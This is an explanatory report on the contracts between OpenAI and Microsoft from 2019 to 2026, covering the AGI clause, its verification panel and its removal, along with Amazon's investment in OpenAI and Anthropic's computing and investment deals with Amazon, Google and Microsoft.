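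In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement under which an expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement, as Willison quotes it, states that "Once AGI is declared by OpenAI", the declaration "will now be verified", which implies that nobody had to verify it before. It also lists Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and Azure's exclusivity for the API, both lasting until AGI, among the elements that the new agreement preserved.

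| Account | Who decides | What ends at AGI | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI | Exclusive rights to intellectual property; Azure's exclusivity for the API | Company announcement about the next agreement |
| Musk's complaint (HackerNoon) | OpenAI's board | Licence covers only pre-AGI technology | Allegation in a lawsuit |
| Ticong | OpenAI's board alone | Access to later models | Press account |
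| *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* | Not clear | Use of new technology | Press account of leaked documents |
| Willison | Not stated | All of Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology | Commentary on OpenAI's posts |
| The Next Web | Microsoft | Unspecified change of terms | Press account |
| heise online | Microsoft | The agreement, if Microsoft chooses | Press account |

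The Next Web and heise online are probably wrong that the clause gave Microsoft the right to walk away. Both were reporting on the clause's removal in April 2026 and mentioned its history only in passing. Such a right would also have been an odd thing to bargain over, since Microsoft would have had the most reason to stay once AGI was reached.

Which rights would have ended is less certain. Willison opens by saying that Microsoft's commercial rights would have become "null and void", which on its face includes rights to older models, while Ticong limits the loss to later ones. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits the narrower reading better, because a model OpenAI licensed in 2022 is still pre-AGI technology even if OpenAI builds something far more capable in 2026.

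### No power over a running model

In all these accounts, the clause affects permissions, exclusivity or money. No account describes a power to switch off a running model.

If the broadest reading is correct, a declaration would have ended Microsoft's licence to every OpenAI model. The copies in Azure would still have been answering requests the next day, without permission, and OpenAI could not have taken them down itself. OpenAI could more easily have kept a new system out of Microsoft's products by not delivering it, but that would not have shut down any running model.

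The clause also left Microsoft in possession of the hardware. If OpenAI's board had declared a system to be AGI, that system could well have been hosted in a Microsoft data centre. Microsoft would have had no right to use the model, but it could still have cut the power.

As these accounts describe it, the clause put no limit on what OpenAI did with AGI. The board could have declared a system AGI, and OpenAI could then have withheld it from Microsoft while selling it through ChatGPT. To keep the system off the market altogether, the board would have had to use its authority over OpenAI, not the contract with Microsoft.

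The clause restricted Microsoft's research. According to Ticong, the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's work to develop AGI on its own until October 2025. Microsoft could therefore lose access to OpenAI's best models while it had no right to build a replacement from the same technology.

The AGI clause probably affected payments too. Ticong reports that under the October 2025 agreement, revenue sharing was to continue until the panel verified AGI. When the companies removed the clause in April 2026, they announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which they would not have needed to say if progress had never affected the payments. It is unclear whether the 2023 agreement already worked this way.

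Heise online's account comes closest to describing a power to cut off OpenAI's computing. It says Microsoft could have terminated the whole partnership once AGI was reached. If that had included the supply of computing, OpenAI would have lost most of its hosting. But heise online does not claim that termination would have covered computing, and its account conflicts with OpenAI's own wording.

### Was it a safeguard?

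OpenAI's founders worried from the start about who would control AGI. In an October 2015 email, one of the exhibits The Verge lists, Altman proposed a "Safety Board" to act as a "second key" before the release of anything dangerous. A month later he suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. In 2017 two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, objected to a structure that could have given Musk sole control of AGI.

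The clause allowed the board of OpenAI's nonprofit to keep the lab's most powerful systems out of Microsoft's products. A company that invests billions of dollars in a lab normally expects rights to whatever the lab builds next, but Microsoft accepted this limit before anyone knew what those systems would be worth. Its agreement would have been much harder to get afterwards.

The board was also free to use the power at the investors' expense. OpenAI told prospective investors in its 2018 term sheet, another of the exhibits, that the nonprofit directors' duties "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit" and that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Directors who owed duties to shareholders would have struggled to justify withholding the company's most valuable product from its largest customer. In 2023, Matt Levine, a finance columnist whom Willison quotes, imagined the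 board handing the investors a cheque for their capped return and sending them away.

The clause's trigger was poorly chosen for a safety measure because it depended on whether a system was better than people at most paid work, not on whether it was dangerous. The licence would still have covered a model that was very good at breaking into computers but useless at everything else, and would have excluded a harmless system that did everyone's office work.

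The definition was also too vague to apply confidently. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, and these would give different results. Much paid work is physical, so a purely digital system might not meet the definition however capable it was. The definition also leaves open whether a system has to outperform the average worker or the best one. The trial did not clear this up. The judge told both sides that the case was about a charitable trust and barred them from going into detail on the risks of AGI, The Information reported before closing arguments.

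By 2025 both chief executives seemed skeptical of the trigger. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had been dismissive in February of companies' own claims to have reached an AGI milestone, according to The Decoder.

The financial test is more precise, but it undermines the argument for the clause as a safeguard. The clause was originally meant to let the board keep AGI out of commercial use. If the test required actual profits, OpenAI would have had to sell its systems until they had made about $100 billion before the board could withhold anything from Microsoft. Reading "ability" as a forecast weakens this objection but brings back the vagueness that a financial figure was presumably meant to remove.

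OpenAI's board had conflicts of interest that pushed both for and against declaring AGI. After a declaration, OpenAI could stop sharing its best technology with Microsoft, which was becoming a competitor, and the board making the decision also oversaw the business that would profit. There was also reason to doubt that the directors would act against Microsoft. Musk's complaint, in a part republished by HackerNoon (2024), alleges that Microsoft and Altman forced out most of the board in November 2023 and replaced them with compliant allies. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer claimed at the trial that Nadella had confirmed personally vetting and approving the new members. Both claims come from OpenAI's opponent in court. But even a board with no ties to Microsoft would have known that a declaration might damage OpenAI's relationship with the company that hosted its models.

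A power like this can provide leverage in negotiations even if no one uses it. In 2025 OpenAI sought Microsoft's support for converting its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft wanted assurance that it would keep its access to the technology. According to Ticong, July press reports about the clause set off weeks of speculation that the partnership was deteriorating. Heise online describes the clause as central to the renegotiation that followed.

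The strength of OpenAI's position depended on which test applied. If a declaration required $100 billion in realised profits, OpenAI could hardly threaten to make one while it was still losing money. Microsoft wanted to change the terms, which suggests it did not think the profit test fully protected it. It may have doubted that "ability" meant money already earned, or been thinking about the years after 2030. Nadella tried to play down the stakes in public, but in October Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any built after AGI.

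## What changed between Microsoft and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026?

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Microsoft gave up exclusive control over where OpenAI's models run and who may sell them. In return, it got a longer licence and payments that no longer depend on whether OpenAI has built AGI. The companies made the change in three steps and announced each one in a short blog post. When Microsoft reported the October 2025 agreement to the US securities regulator, it attached the companies' joint post as an exhibit, so the filing largely repeats the announcement.

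The three later columns of the table below come from those announcements, except for entries marked "press". The first column has weaker sources, namely the trial court's order in Musk's lawsuit, Musk's own complaint and press accounts.

| Term | 2019–2023 | January 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Azure only | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity; OpenAI may build some of its own | No first refusal; OpenAI buys $250 billion more of Azure services | Azure is the "primary" cloud, and products ship there first |
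| Sale through other clouds | Apparently none | None for the API | None for the API until AGI, except to US national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud |
| Model licence | One model for one year, later all pre-AGI technology | For use in products such as Copilot, through 2030 | Exclusive until AGI; runs through 2032 and includes post-AGI models | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
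| Research IP | No separate term known | No separate term announced | Until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Transfers winding down (press, quoting OpenAI) |
| AGI | OpenAI's board decides; later technology falls outside the licence | Not mentioned | OpenAI declares; an expert panel verifies | Not mentioned; clause removed (press) |
| Revenue share | Terms unclear | Flows both ways | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft stops paying |
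| Equity | Capped claim on profits, for $13 billion invested or promised | "Major investor" | About 27%, valued at about $135 billion | "Major shareholder" |

### From exclusive supplier to first refusal

While OpenAI could rent machines only from Microsoft, any shortage at Microsoft also limited OpenAI. Altman has complained about Microsoft's ability to meet OpenAI's computing needs, according to Windows Central.

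On 21 January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a very large data centre project with other partners, and the two companies loosened their arrangement. Microsoft (2025) said its exclusivity on new capacity would become a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could get more capacity from another supplier only if Microsoft first declined to provide it.

How much a right like this constrained OpenAI depends on details that Microsoft left out, such as how long it had to answer and whether it had to match a rival's price. A one-week deadline would have made little difference to OpenAI, but a six-month one could have delayed a training run. Microsoft also wrote that it had "approved" OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity, primarily for research and training, which suggests that OpenAI needed its permission.

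OpenAI could now train models on other companies' computers, but the rules for selling access to those models did not change. Its API remained exclusive to Azure under a contract lasting through 2030, so developers still reached the models through Microsoft's cloud.

### The October 2025 agreement

The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September, which OpenAI (2025) announced without giving any terms, and a definitive agreement followed on 28 October.

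Microsoft backed OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation and held a stake of roughly 27% afterward. The stake was valued at about $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The percentage is "as-converted" and "diluted", meaning it counts the shares that would exist if investors and employees turned their other claims into ordinary shares. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft's share would have been 32.5%.

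Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing purchases in exchange for a contract in which OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. The post doesn't specify the period for the spending or what happens if OpenAI falls short.

OpenAI also gained some freedom over its products. It could develop products jointly with other companies, but any resulting API products would be exclusive to Azure. It could serve US national security customers on any cloud. It could also publish the weights of models that met "requisite capability criteria", but the companies did not announce what the criteria were or who would apply them.

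Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds", presumably a ceiling on the computing used to train them. The companies said these thresholds were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models, so the limit probably did not constrain Microsoft at the time.

### The panel that would verify AGI

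After October, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel had to verify the declaration. A verified declaration would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's research methods. But Microsoft's licence would have continued through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Before October, a declaration could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's new models.

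The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration. OpenAI had good reason to make one, since it would then have been free to sell its API through other clouds and stop sharing its revenue. But nothing in the announced terms let the panel act on its own initiative, so it would have had no role if OpenAI had built a system that met the definition without declaring it. This made the panel a poor way to find out whether anyone had built a dangerous system, though it could settle a commercial dispute.

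The companies announced almost nothing else about the panel. In the October post, they did not name its members or explain how many there would be, who would choose them, or what would make them independent. They also did not say how long the panel could take, whether it could examine unreleased models, or whether either company could appeal.

The companies also did not publish the test. In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they did not quote the definition. The panel might have had to apply the 2019 wording about "most economically valuable work", the reported $100 billion profit test, or both. The profit test would mostly have required expertise in accounting.

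### Were the weights research?

The October agreement set different end dates for Microsoft's rights to research IP (intellectual property) and its rights to other IP. OpenAI defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Microsoft's rights to these methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

The post excludes the weights from research IP, along with model architecture (the design of the network), inference code, fine-tuning code and data centre technology. Microsoft kept its rights to all of these, apparently until 2032. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, a trade article from early 2026, also lists weights among the things Microsoft could access. The longer licence therefore covered what a company needs to run and adapt a finished model, but Microsoft would have lost its rights to the methods for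 training the next one.

The post gives "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP, then introduces the exclusion of weights with "Beyond that". The most natural reading is that research IP includes the weights of models OpenAI uses only in-house, but not the weights of models it sells.

Suppose that in 2031 OpenAI sells one model through ChatGPT and keeps a stronger one for its own researchers. On this reading, Microsoft would have rights to the first model but not the second, so OpenAI could keep a model from Microsoft by not releasing it to anyone. Before 2031, and before AGI, Microsoft's research rights would have extended to models OpenAI held back. The post doesn't explain whether OpenAI had to give Microsoft copies of those models, or whether Microsoft could use them in products.

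### Amazon's $50 billion

Four months later, on 27 February 2026, OpenAI made a deal with Amazon, Microsoft's largest cloud rival. Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI at the end of March and up to $35 billion later, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a securities filing. According to GeekWire, OpenAI also expanded its existing $38 billion cloud agreement with AWS by $100 billion over eight years, and AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to build and manage AI agents.

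Two days before the signing, The Information reported that the later $35 billion could depend on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching an AGI milestone. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed the report and said the parties were still negotiating.

The contract confirms the part about a listing. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter that sets out the investment, required Amazon to buy all its remaining shares once OpenAI gave notice that it was going public, with at least four weeks to pay. The letter also let OpenAI demand the money by sending a "Mandatory Funding Notice", but Amazon blacked out the event that would justify one.

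That event could have been an AGI milestone, but no public evidence proves it. Altman told CNBC on the day of the announcement, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. Altman's remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because a milestone that releases money does not stop a deal. LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek article based on the Financial Times, describes the other condition as the launch of an innovative product, which fits neither account very well.

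Amazon then paid without waiting for a listing. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion shortly afterwards, according to a filing of 31 July cited in PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). Amazon gave no reason for not waiting. LiFO reports that neither condition had been met and that Amazon now owned about 5% of OpenAI.

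The letter allowed Amazon to buy the shares at any time, so the payment doesn't show that OpenAI reached a secret milestone. By paying the full $35 billion, Amazon gave up some of its leverage. The commitment would have lapsed if the companies' collaboration agreement had ended, so until July OpenAI had a large financial incentive to keep that agreement in place.

### The dispute over "stateless" APIs

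Amazon and OpenAI also planned to build a Stateful Runtime Environment to run inside Amazon Bedrock. This plan came close to breaking OpenAI's promise to keep the API on Azure, and may have broken it.

In a stateless exchange, an application sends a prompt, the model responds and the connection ends. The application has to resend any earlier messages the model needs. A stateful service stores the context itself, so an agent can use its previous work and continue a task across several systems.

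On the day of the Amazon deal, Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" OpenAI APIs. They said that Frontier and any stateless calls resulting from the work with Amazon would run on Azure, and that the deal changed none of the terms they had shared in October. But the October post had reserved API products for Azure without using the word "stateless". Either the unpublished contract already contained this distinction, or the companies were now describing the promise more narrowly.

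The distinction is hard to apply to an agent, which has to query a model at every step no matter how much the surrounding software stores. If the software in Bedrock sends each query as a self-contained request, those requests closely resemble stateless API calls and belong on Azure. If the software and the model are a single product, OpenAI could argue that it was not selling an API, and the October terms allowed non-API products on any cloud.

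In March, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering a lawsuit against both companies. According to Techzine, a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, "We know our contract." TechSpot reports that the dispute centres on the Stateful Runtime Environment. Microsoft's executives believed that the plan was unworkable and would violate the spirit of the contract, "if not the letter", according to The American Bazaar. That phrase suggests they were not certain of winning.

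Microsoft was milder on the record. Carey (2026), in *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*, quotes a company comment referring to the joint statement on stateless APIs. The four articles add detail but little further evidence, since they all repeat one report with unnamed sources. None of them describes a threat to cut off OpenAI's computing. Microsoft reportedly planned to sue over where the models ran, but it doesn't appear to have done so before the companies changed the contract.

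### The April 2026 amendment

The terms announced on 27 April let OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (Irish Times, 2026, reprinted from the Financial Times) predicted that this would let the Amazon arrangement go ahead, including the sale of Frontier through AWS. The new terms effectively ended the argument over stateless APIs, since OpenAI no longer needed to prove that the new service wasn't one.

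OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, the "and" means that if Microsoft could support a new product but refused to, the exception would not apply and OpenAI could not launch the product anywhere else first. This is probably careless drafting. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'OpenAI Is Going To Eat Microsoft Alive' Remark Returns* paraphrases the exception with "or", which makes more commercial sense. But if the contract has the same wording as the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers have reason to worry.

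The Irish Times reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its product revenue, including sales on rival clouds, and that Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI 20% of its own sales of OpenAI's technology. One of the newspaper's sources thought the cap on OpenAI's payments would probably be annual, but OpenAI announced a "total cap". The article also says Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence "after 2032", whereas the announcement says the licence is now non-exclusive and runs through 2032. The companies' own wording is better evidence on both points.

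The April announcement never mentions AGI. Its closest reference is a promise that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". News outlets, including The Irish Times and the news agency WAM in *Microsoft, OpenAI rewrite partnership* (2026), reported that the AGI clause had been removed. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, adding that Microsoft no longer feared OpenAI would trigger the clause.

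The announced terms make these reports plausible. Under the October terms, a verified AGI declaration would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its revenue share and its rights to research. By April, the exclusivity had already ended. The revenue share now has a fixed end date, and OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had set up a process to stop transferring "frontier research IP other than what is necessary for Microsoft to commercialise". This left the panel very little to decide. The one unresolved term is the set of compute thresholds on Microsoft's own AGI work, which the April announcement doesn't mention.

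OpenAI's exception for what Microsoft needs "to commercialise" must cover the weights of any model that Microsoft serves from its own machines. It might also cover some training methods, if Microsoft needs them to adapt a model for its customers. OpenAI did not explain who decides what Microsoft needs.

### What became of the guardrails?

The only safety condition the companies announced on Microsoft's licence was the "appropriate safety guardrails" of October 2025, which applied to models built after AGI. The companies never described these guardrails, so they could have meant anything from content filters to restrictions on who may hold the weights. It is also unclear whether OpenAI, Microsoft or both would have decided what was appropriate.

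The April announcement omits them, but they may still be in force. Terms that an amendment does not change normally stay in effect, and OpenAI wrote that Microsoft would "continue to have" its licence.

But the guardrails depended on a distinction between models built before and after AGI, which OpenAI's declaration and the panel's verdict were meant to establish. If the companies removed that whole process, as press reports suggest, the guardrails would still exist but never apply, unless the companies also tied them to something else, such as a model's dangerous capabilities. Neither company has announced a replacement.

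Losing the guardrails would matter, though it is hard to know how much. Microsoft's licence runs for more than six years from the amendment and may eventually cover models far more capable than today's. If the guardrails have gone, any safety condition on Microsoft's use of those models would have to come from unpublished terms, the law or Microsoft's own policies.

### Since April

The April terms still appear to be in force. Press accounts from November 2026, including *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors, and coverage in IBTimes UK, describe them as current and mention no later amendment.

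Microsoft's stake is harder to state precisely than it was in October. In April, The Irish Times still valued it at $135 billion, probably repeating the October figure. The newspaper also put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, which would make a 27% stake worth about $230 billion. New investors have diluted existing shareholders since October, and TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft e OpenAI* reports that Microsoft took part in the March 2026 funding round without disclosing how much it invested.

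OpenAI is still a major customer of Microsoft after the end of exclusivity. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft Aktie*, and OpenAI owed it $6 billion at the end of that year. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this revenue reached $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft now has more to lose if OpenAI moves to other providers, which it can no longer prevent.

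The contracts may become public when OpenAI lists its shares. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company has confidentially filed a registration statement. But Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026 as "ill-advised" amid concern over AI safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Even then, OpenAI could redact sensitive terms, as Amazon did with its funding milestone.

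## What did Amazon, Google and Microsoft get from Anthropic?

Anthropic must now pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, and all three resell Claude. No public source shows that any of them has an exclusive right to host or sell Claude, or a general licence to Anthropic's technology. Anthropic never depended on one backer the way OpenAI once depended on Microsoft. Google already owned shares in Anthropic when Amazon invested in 2023, and Microsoft joined them in November 2025.

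Some of the share and loan terms come from the financing agreements that Anthropic published with its registration statement in October 2026. The spending minimums come from press accounts of the prospectus's summary of the cloud contracts. Anthropic revised some of these minimums a week later in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Almost everything public about hosting and early access comes from announcements and press reports.

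### Amazon

In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. In return, Amazon and its customers would get preferential access to Anthropic's technology, according to Salzburger Nachrichten's *Amazon pumpt Milliarden in KI-Entwickler Anthropic*. Anthropic agreed to run its AI mainly on AWS and bought thousands of Amazon's AI chips. This commitment was much weaker than the exclusivity Microsoft had at OpenAI, and it left Anthropic free to keep renting compute from Google.

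Amazon announced a second $4 billion investment in Anthropic in November 2024. AWS, already Anthropic's primary cloud provider, also became its primary training partner. Anthropic agreed to train and run its future models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and to help Amazon improve Trainium's hardware and software.

AWS customers also had an unspecified period after each new Claude model appeared when only they could fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. This is the clearest early-access term that any of the three partners has announced, but it lets Amazon's customers customise a model early and does not cover access before release. In practice, AWS must receive a model somewhat early for Bedrock to offer it on launch day. No announcement describes how early, or what Amazon's staff may do with the model before launch.

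Amazon and Anthropic expanded their partnership on 20 April 2026. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and promised up to $20 billion more if certain commercial milestones were met, while Anthropic committed over $100 billion to AWS over ten years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Anthropic Expand Strategic Collaboration* (2026). Anthropic secured up to five gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

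The deal covers three generations of chips, Trainium2 to Trainium4, with an option to buy later ones, according to IT Brief Australia's *Anthropic expands Amazon tie-up in USD $5 billion deal* (2026). Most of the capacity did not exist yet. Amazon expected to have nearly one gigawatt running by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Amazon has also built a data centre campus called Rainier solely for training and running Anthropic's models.

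Amazon's engineers received access to Claude to improve Amazon's products, according to Neowin's *Amazon and Anthropic sign $100 billion AI infrastructure deal*. This may be the same access any large customer buys. The article does not mention Amazon receiving Anthropic's training methods or the right to build a new model from Claude.

The April terms also explain the $5 billion gap between reports of Amazon's total investment. Amazon had invested $8 billion before April, and the first payment of $5 billion brought the total to $13 billion. According to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*, Amazon bought $10 billion of that stock in the second quarter. It must therefore have paid another $5 billion by the end of June, presumably the first instalment of the promised $20 billion. That makes $18 billion invested and $15 billion to come, which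 matches the figures in Hindustan Times. The $20 billion option and $15 billion financing facility that Mint lists separately are probably the same money counted at two dates.

Amazon will release the remaining $15 billion in $5 billion instalments. According to Mint, Anthropic must meet computing-capacity milestones to receive them. Rijo, who read the exhibits, writes that the suppliers' financing depends partly on how many chips arrive. If the milestones count chips that Amazon delivers, late deliveries by Amazon would also delay its payments to Anthropic.

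Amazon made its early investments through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Hindustan Times reports that $6.2 billion of outstanding notes could convert into 1.84 billion shares, or 11% of Anthropic, in addition to the roughly 9% that Amazon held before the listing. At the opening price of $111.50 on 19 November, the 1.84 billion shares would have been worth about $205 billion.

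Amazon planned to convert only part of these notes at the listing, which accounts for the 14.7% stake that Sostav reports. Converting all of them would have given it 23.8%. Both figures are above the 12% cap on Amazon's stake, so either Amazon has waived the cap or the contract counts the shares differently. Because Amazon can waive the cap by itself, the cap does not protect Anthropic. Amazon may want it for its own reasons, perhaps to stay below a threshold in accounting or competition rules.

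### Google

Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, more than Amazon had. It has committed another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets, which according to Rijo are revenue targets. Amazon's remaining investment depends instead on computing capacity.

Google's stake is capped at 14.99%, but Google can waive the cap. Sostav reports that Google agreed to buy $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing and would own 13.7% afterwards. NDTV Profit reports that any such purchase reduces the financing still available, so Google's remaining commitment should now be about $10 billion.

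Anthropic signed its current hosting contract with Google in March 2026 and amended it several times through October. It must spend at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033 and pay the difference if it falls short, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The minimum rose while Anthropic was preparing to go public, from $111 billion in a draft prospectus, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, to $114.5 billion in the October filing.

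Sean calculates that, spread evenly over each contract, Google's minimum is about $16.5 billion a year and Amazon's is about $11 billion. Yet Anthropic described AWS as its "primary cloud provider and training partner" in a 2026 funding announcement on the website of GIC, one of its investors. That could still be accurate, because the minimums don't show how much Anthropic actually uses each provider or for what. But neither company has published criteria for "primary", so Amazon might struggle to enforce that status if Anthropic moved most of its work to Google.

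Google also supplies Anthropic with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of new TPU capacity, starting in 2027. The funding announcement on GIC's site lists the capacity as five gigawatts, the same as in the Amazon deal. Anthropic also expects to pay Google and other providers between $125 billion and $150 billion for further TPU capacity to be delivered from 2028 to 2031.

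Anthropic will get some TPUs through deals outside Google's cloud, in which a special-purpose company borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees much of the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion and Broadcom has announced another worth $63 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt*. Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom now total $161.2 billion.

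Google could slow Anthropic's growth because it influences how many chips Anthropic can get and what software those chips run, though it cannot switch off a leased chip in somebody else's building.

### Microsoft

The Microsoft partnership is the newest and least documented. In November 2025, a month after Microsoft renegotiated its agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure. Microsoft and the chip company Nvidia planned to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, according to Reuters, cited in Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*.

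The commitment has since grown by half, to $44.9 billion. It runs from November 2026 to June 2033, so the spending period began a year after the companies signed. The draft prospectus had put the figure at $31 billion, so most of the increase came within weeks or months of the listing. Sean reports that Microsoft will deliver the capacity in separate blocks, and that it told investors in late October that some of the graphics chips it rents from other companies would arrive late. Some machines that run Claude "on Azure" could therefore belong to a company that has no contract with Anthropic.

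Microsoft also joined the private share sale. Sostav puts the total at $26 billion, of which Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, so Microsoft and four other companies shared the remaining $6 billion. The press accounts do not give the size of Microsoft's stake, any cap on it or the votes attached to it.

Microsoft got Claude as an alternative to OpenAI's models for Foundry and Copilot. Anthropic runs Claude in Foundry, so Microsoft can sell it there without having a copy.

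### Fees, copies and early access

In 2025 the cloud companies sold $2.16 billion of Claude, and Anthropic paid them about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar of sales, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). That share seems to have risen sharply. In the first half of 2026, sales through cloud companies were about $7.8 billion, while fees to all resellers rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Other resellers may have received some of that increase, but if nearly all of it went to the three clouds, they kept about 35 cents per dollar of sales.

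As resellers, the cloud providers can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Anthropic warns investors that this could affect how its partners allocate computing capacity. For example, the partners could use the information to charge Anthropic more for scarce chips or to reserve the chips for their own models.

The table sets out the public terms for each partner. "Not public" means that such a term could exist in an unpublished contract.

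| Term | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending (prospectus, via press) | $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Shares (prospectus, via press) | Non-voting; 14.7% expected after listing; 12% cap that Amazon can waive | Non-voting; 13.7% expected after listing; 14.99% cap that Google can waive | Size and votes not public |
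| Hosting exclusivity | None; "primary" cloud and training partner (announcements) | None | None |
| Exclusive right to sell Claude | None | None | None |
| Model licence | Must allow AWS to run Claude on Bedrock; wording and limits not public | Must allow Google to run Claude on its platform; wording and limits not public | Resale of a service that Anthropic runs; any wider licence not public |
| Custody of weights | AWS holds a copy for Bedrock (inferred from AWS documentation) | Probably holds a copy for the service it manages | No separate copy in Microsoft's own accounts described |
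| Early access | "Preferential access" (2023, press); early fine-tuning for customers (2024, announcement); current status not public | Not public | Not public |

It is fairly certain that none of the three companies has general exclusivity. The contracts are not available, but Anthropic openly rents computing capacity from all three and sells through all three. When it announced the April deal with Amazon, it advertised that Claude was on all three of the largest clouds, which it would be unlikely to do if that breached a promise to one of them. One company could still have a narrower exclusive right, such as early access to one feature in one region.

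The licence is harder to assess because its wording is unpublished. AWS copies Anthropic's software into its own accounts, so Anthropic must have given it some permission to hold and run the model. Outsiders can't tell whether that permission covers every future Claude, how long it lasts after a disagreement, or whether Amazon may use its copy for anything besides serving customers. For instance, a company with Claude's weights could generate millions of answers and use them to train a smaller model. Most model developers forbid this in their ordinary terms of service, but those terms may not apply to a partner with a negotiated contract.

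None of the companies has announced a parity clause, which would require Anthropic to offer the same models on a partner's platform at the same time as on its own service. Some models are missing from the partners' catalogues (the service Google manages lacks Claude Fable 5.2, for example), which suggests that any such clause has large exceptions. But if the clause were loosely worded, Anthropic could comply by offering the missing models through the versions of the partners' platforms that it runs itself.

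### How several chips weaken each supplier's hold

Anthropic has written its own software to spread work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News. If Amazon closed Anthropic's account, the software could send new requests to machines elsewhere.

Anthropic also has many other suppliers. Its minimum commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, about 31% of its $895.4 billion in commitments. Besides the Broadcom leases and the SpaceX contract, it rents Nvidia chips from CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, under a multiyear deal reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). The Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes also lists up to $86 billion for two smaller clouds, Nscale and Lambda. These commitments are for future spending, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft may supply more than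 31% of Anthropic's computing today. Anthropic does not publish the split.

Anthropic's research computing also gives it some protection if a supplier withdraws capacity. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, and serving free users at most another 7%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The rest went on training, research and internal use. If a supplier with 40% of Anthropic's capacity withdrew it overnight, the remaining 60% would still be well above the third or so that users need, so Anthropic could keep Claude running by stopping its research. A cloud investor acting alone could probably delay the next Claude more easily than it could take the current one offline.

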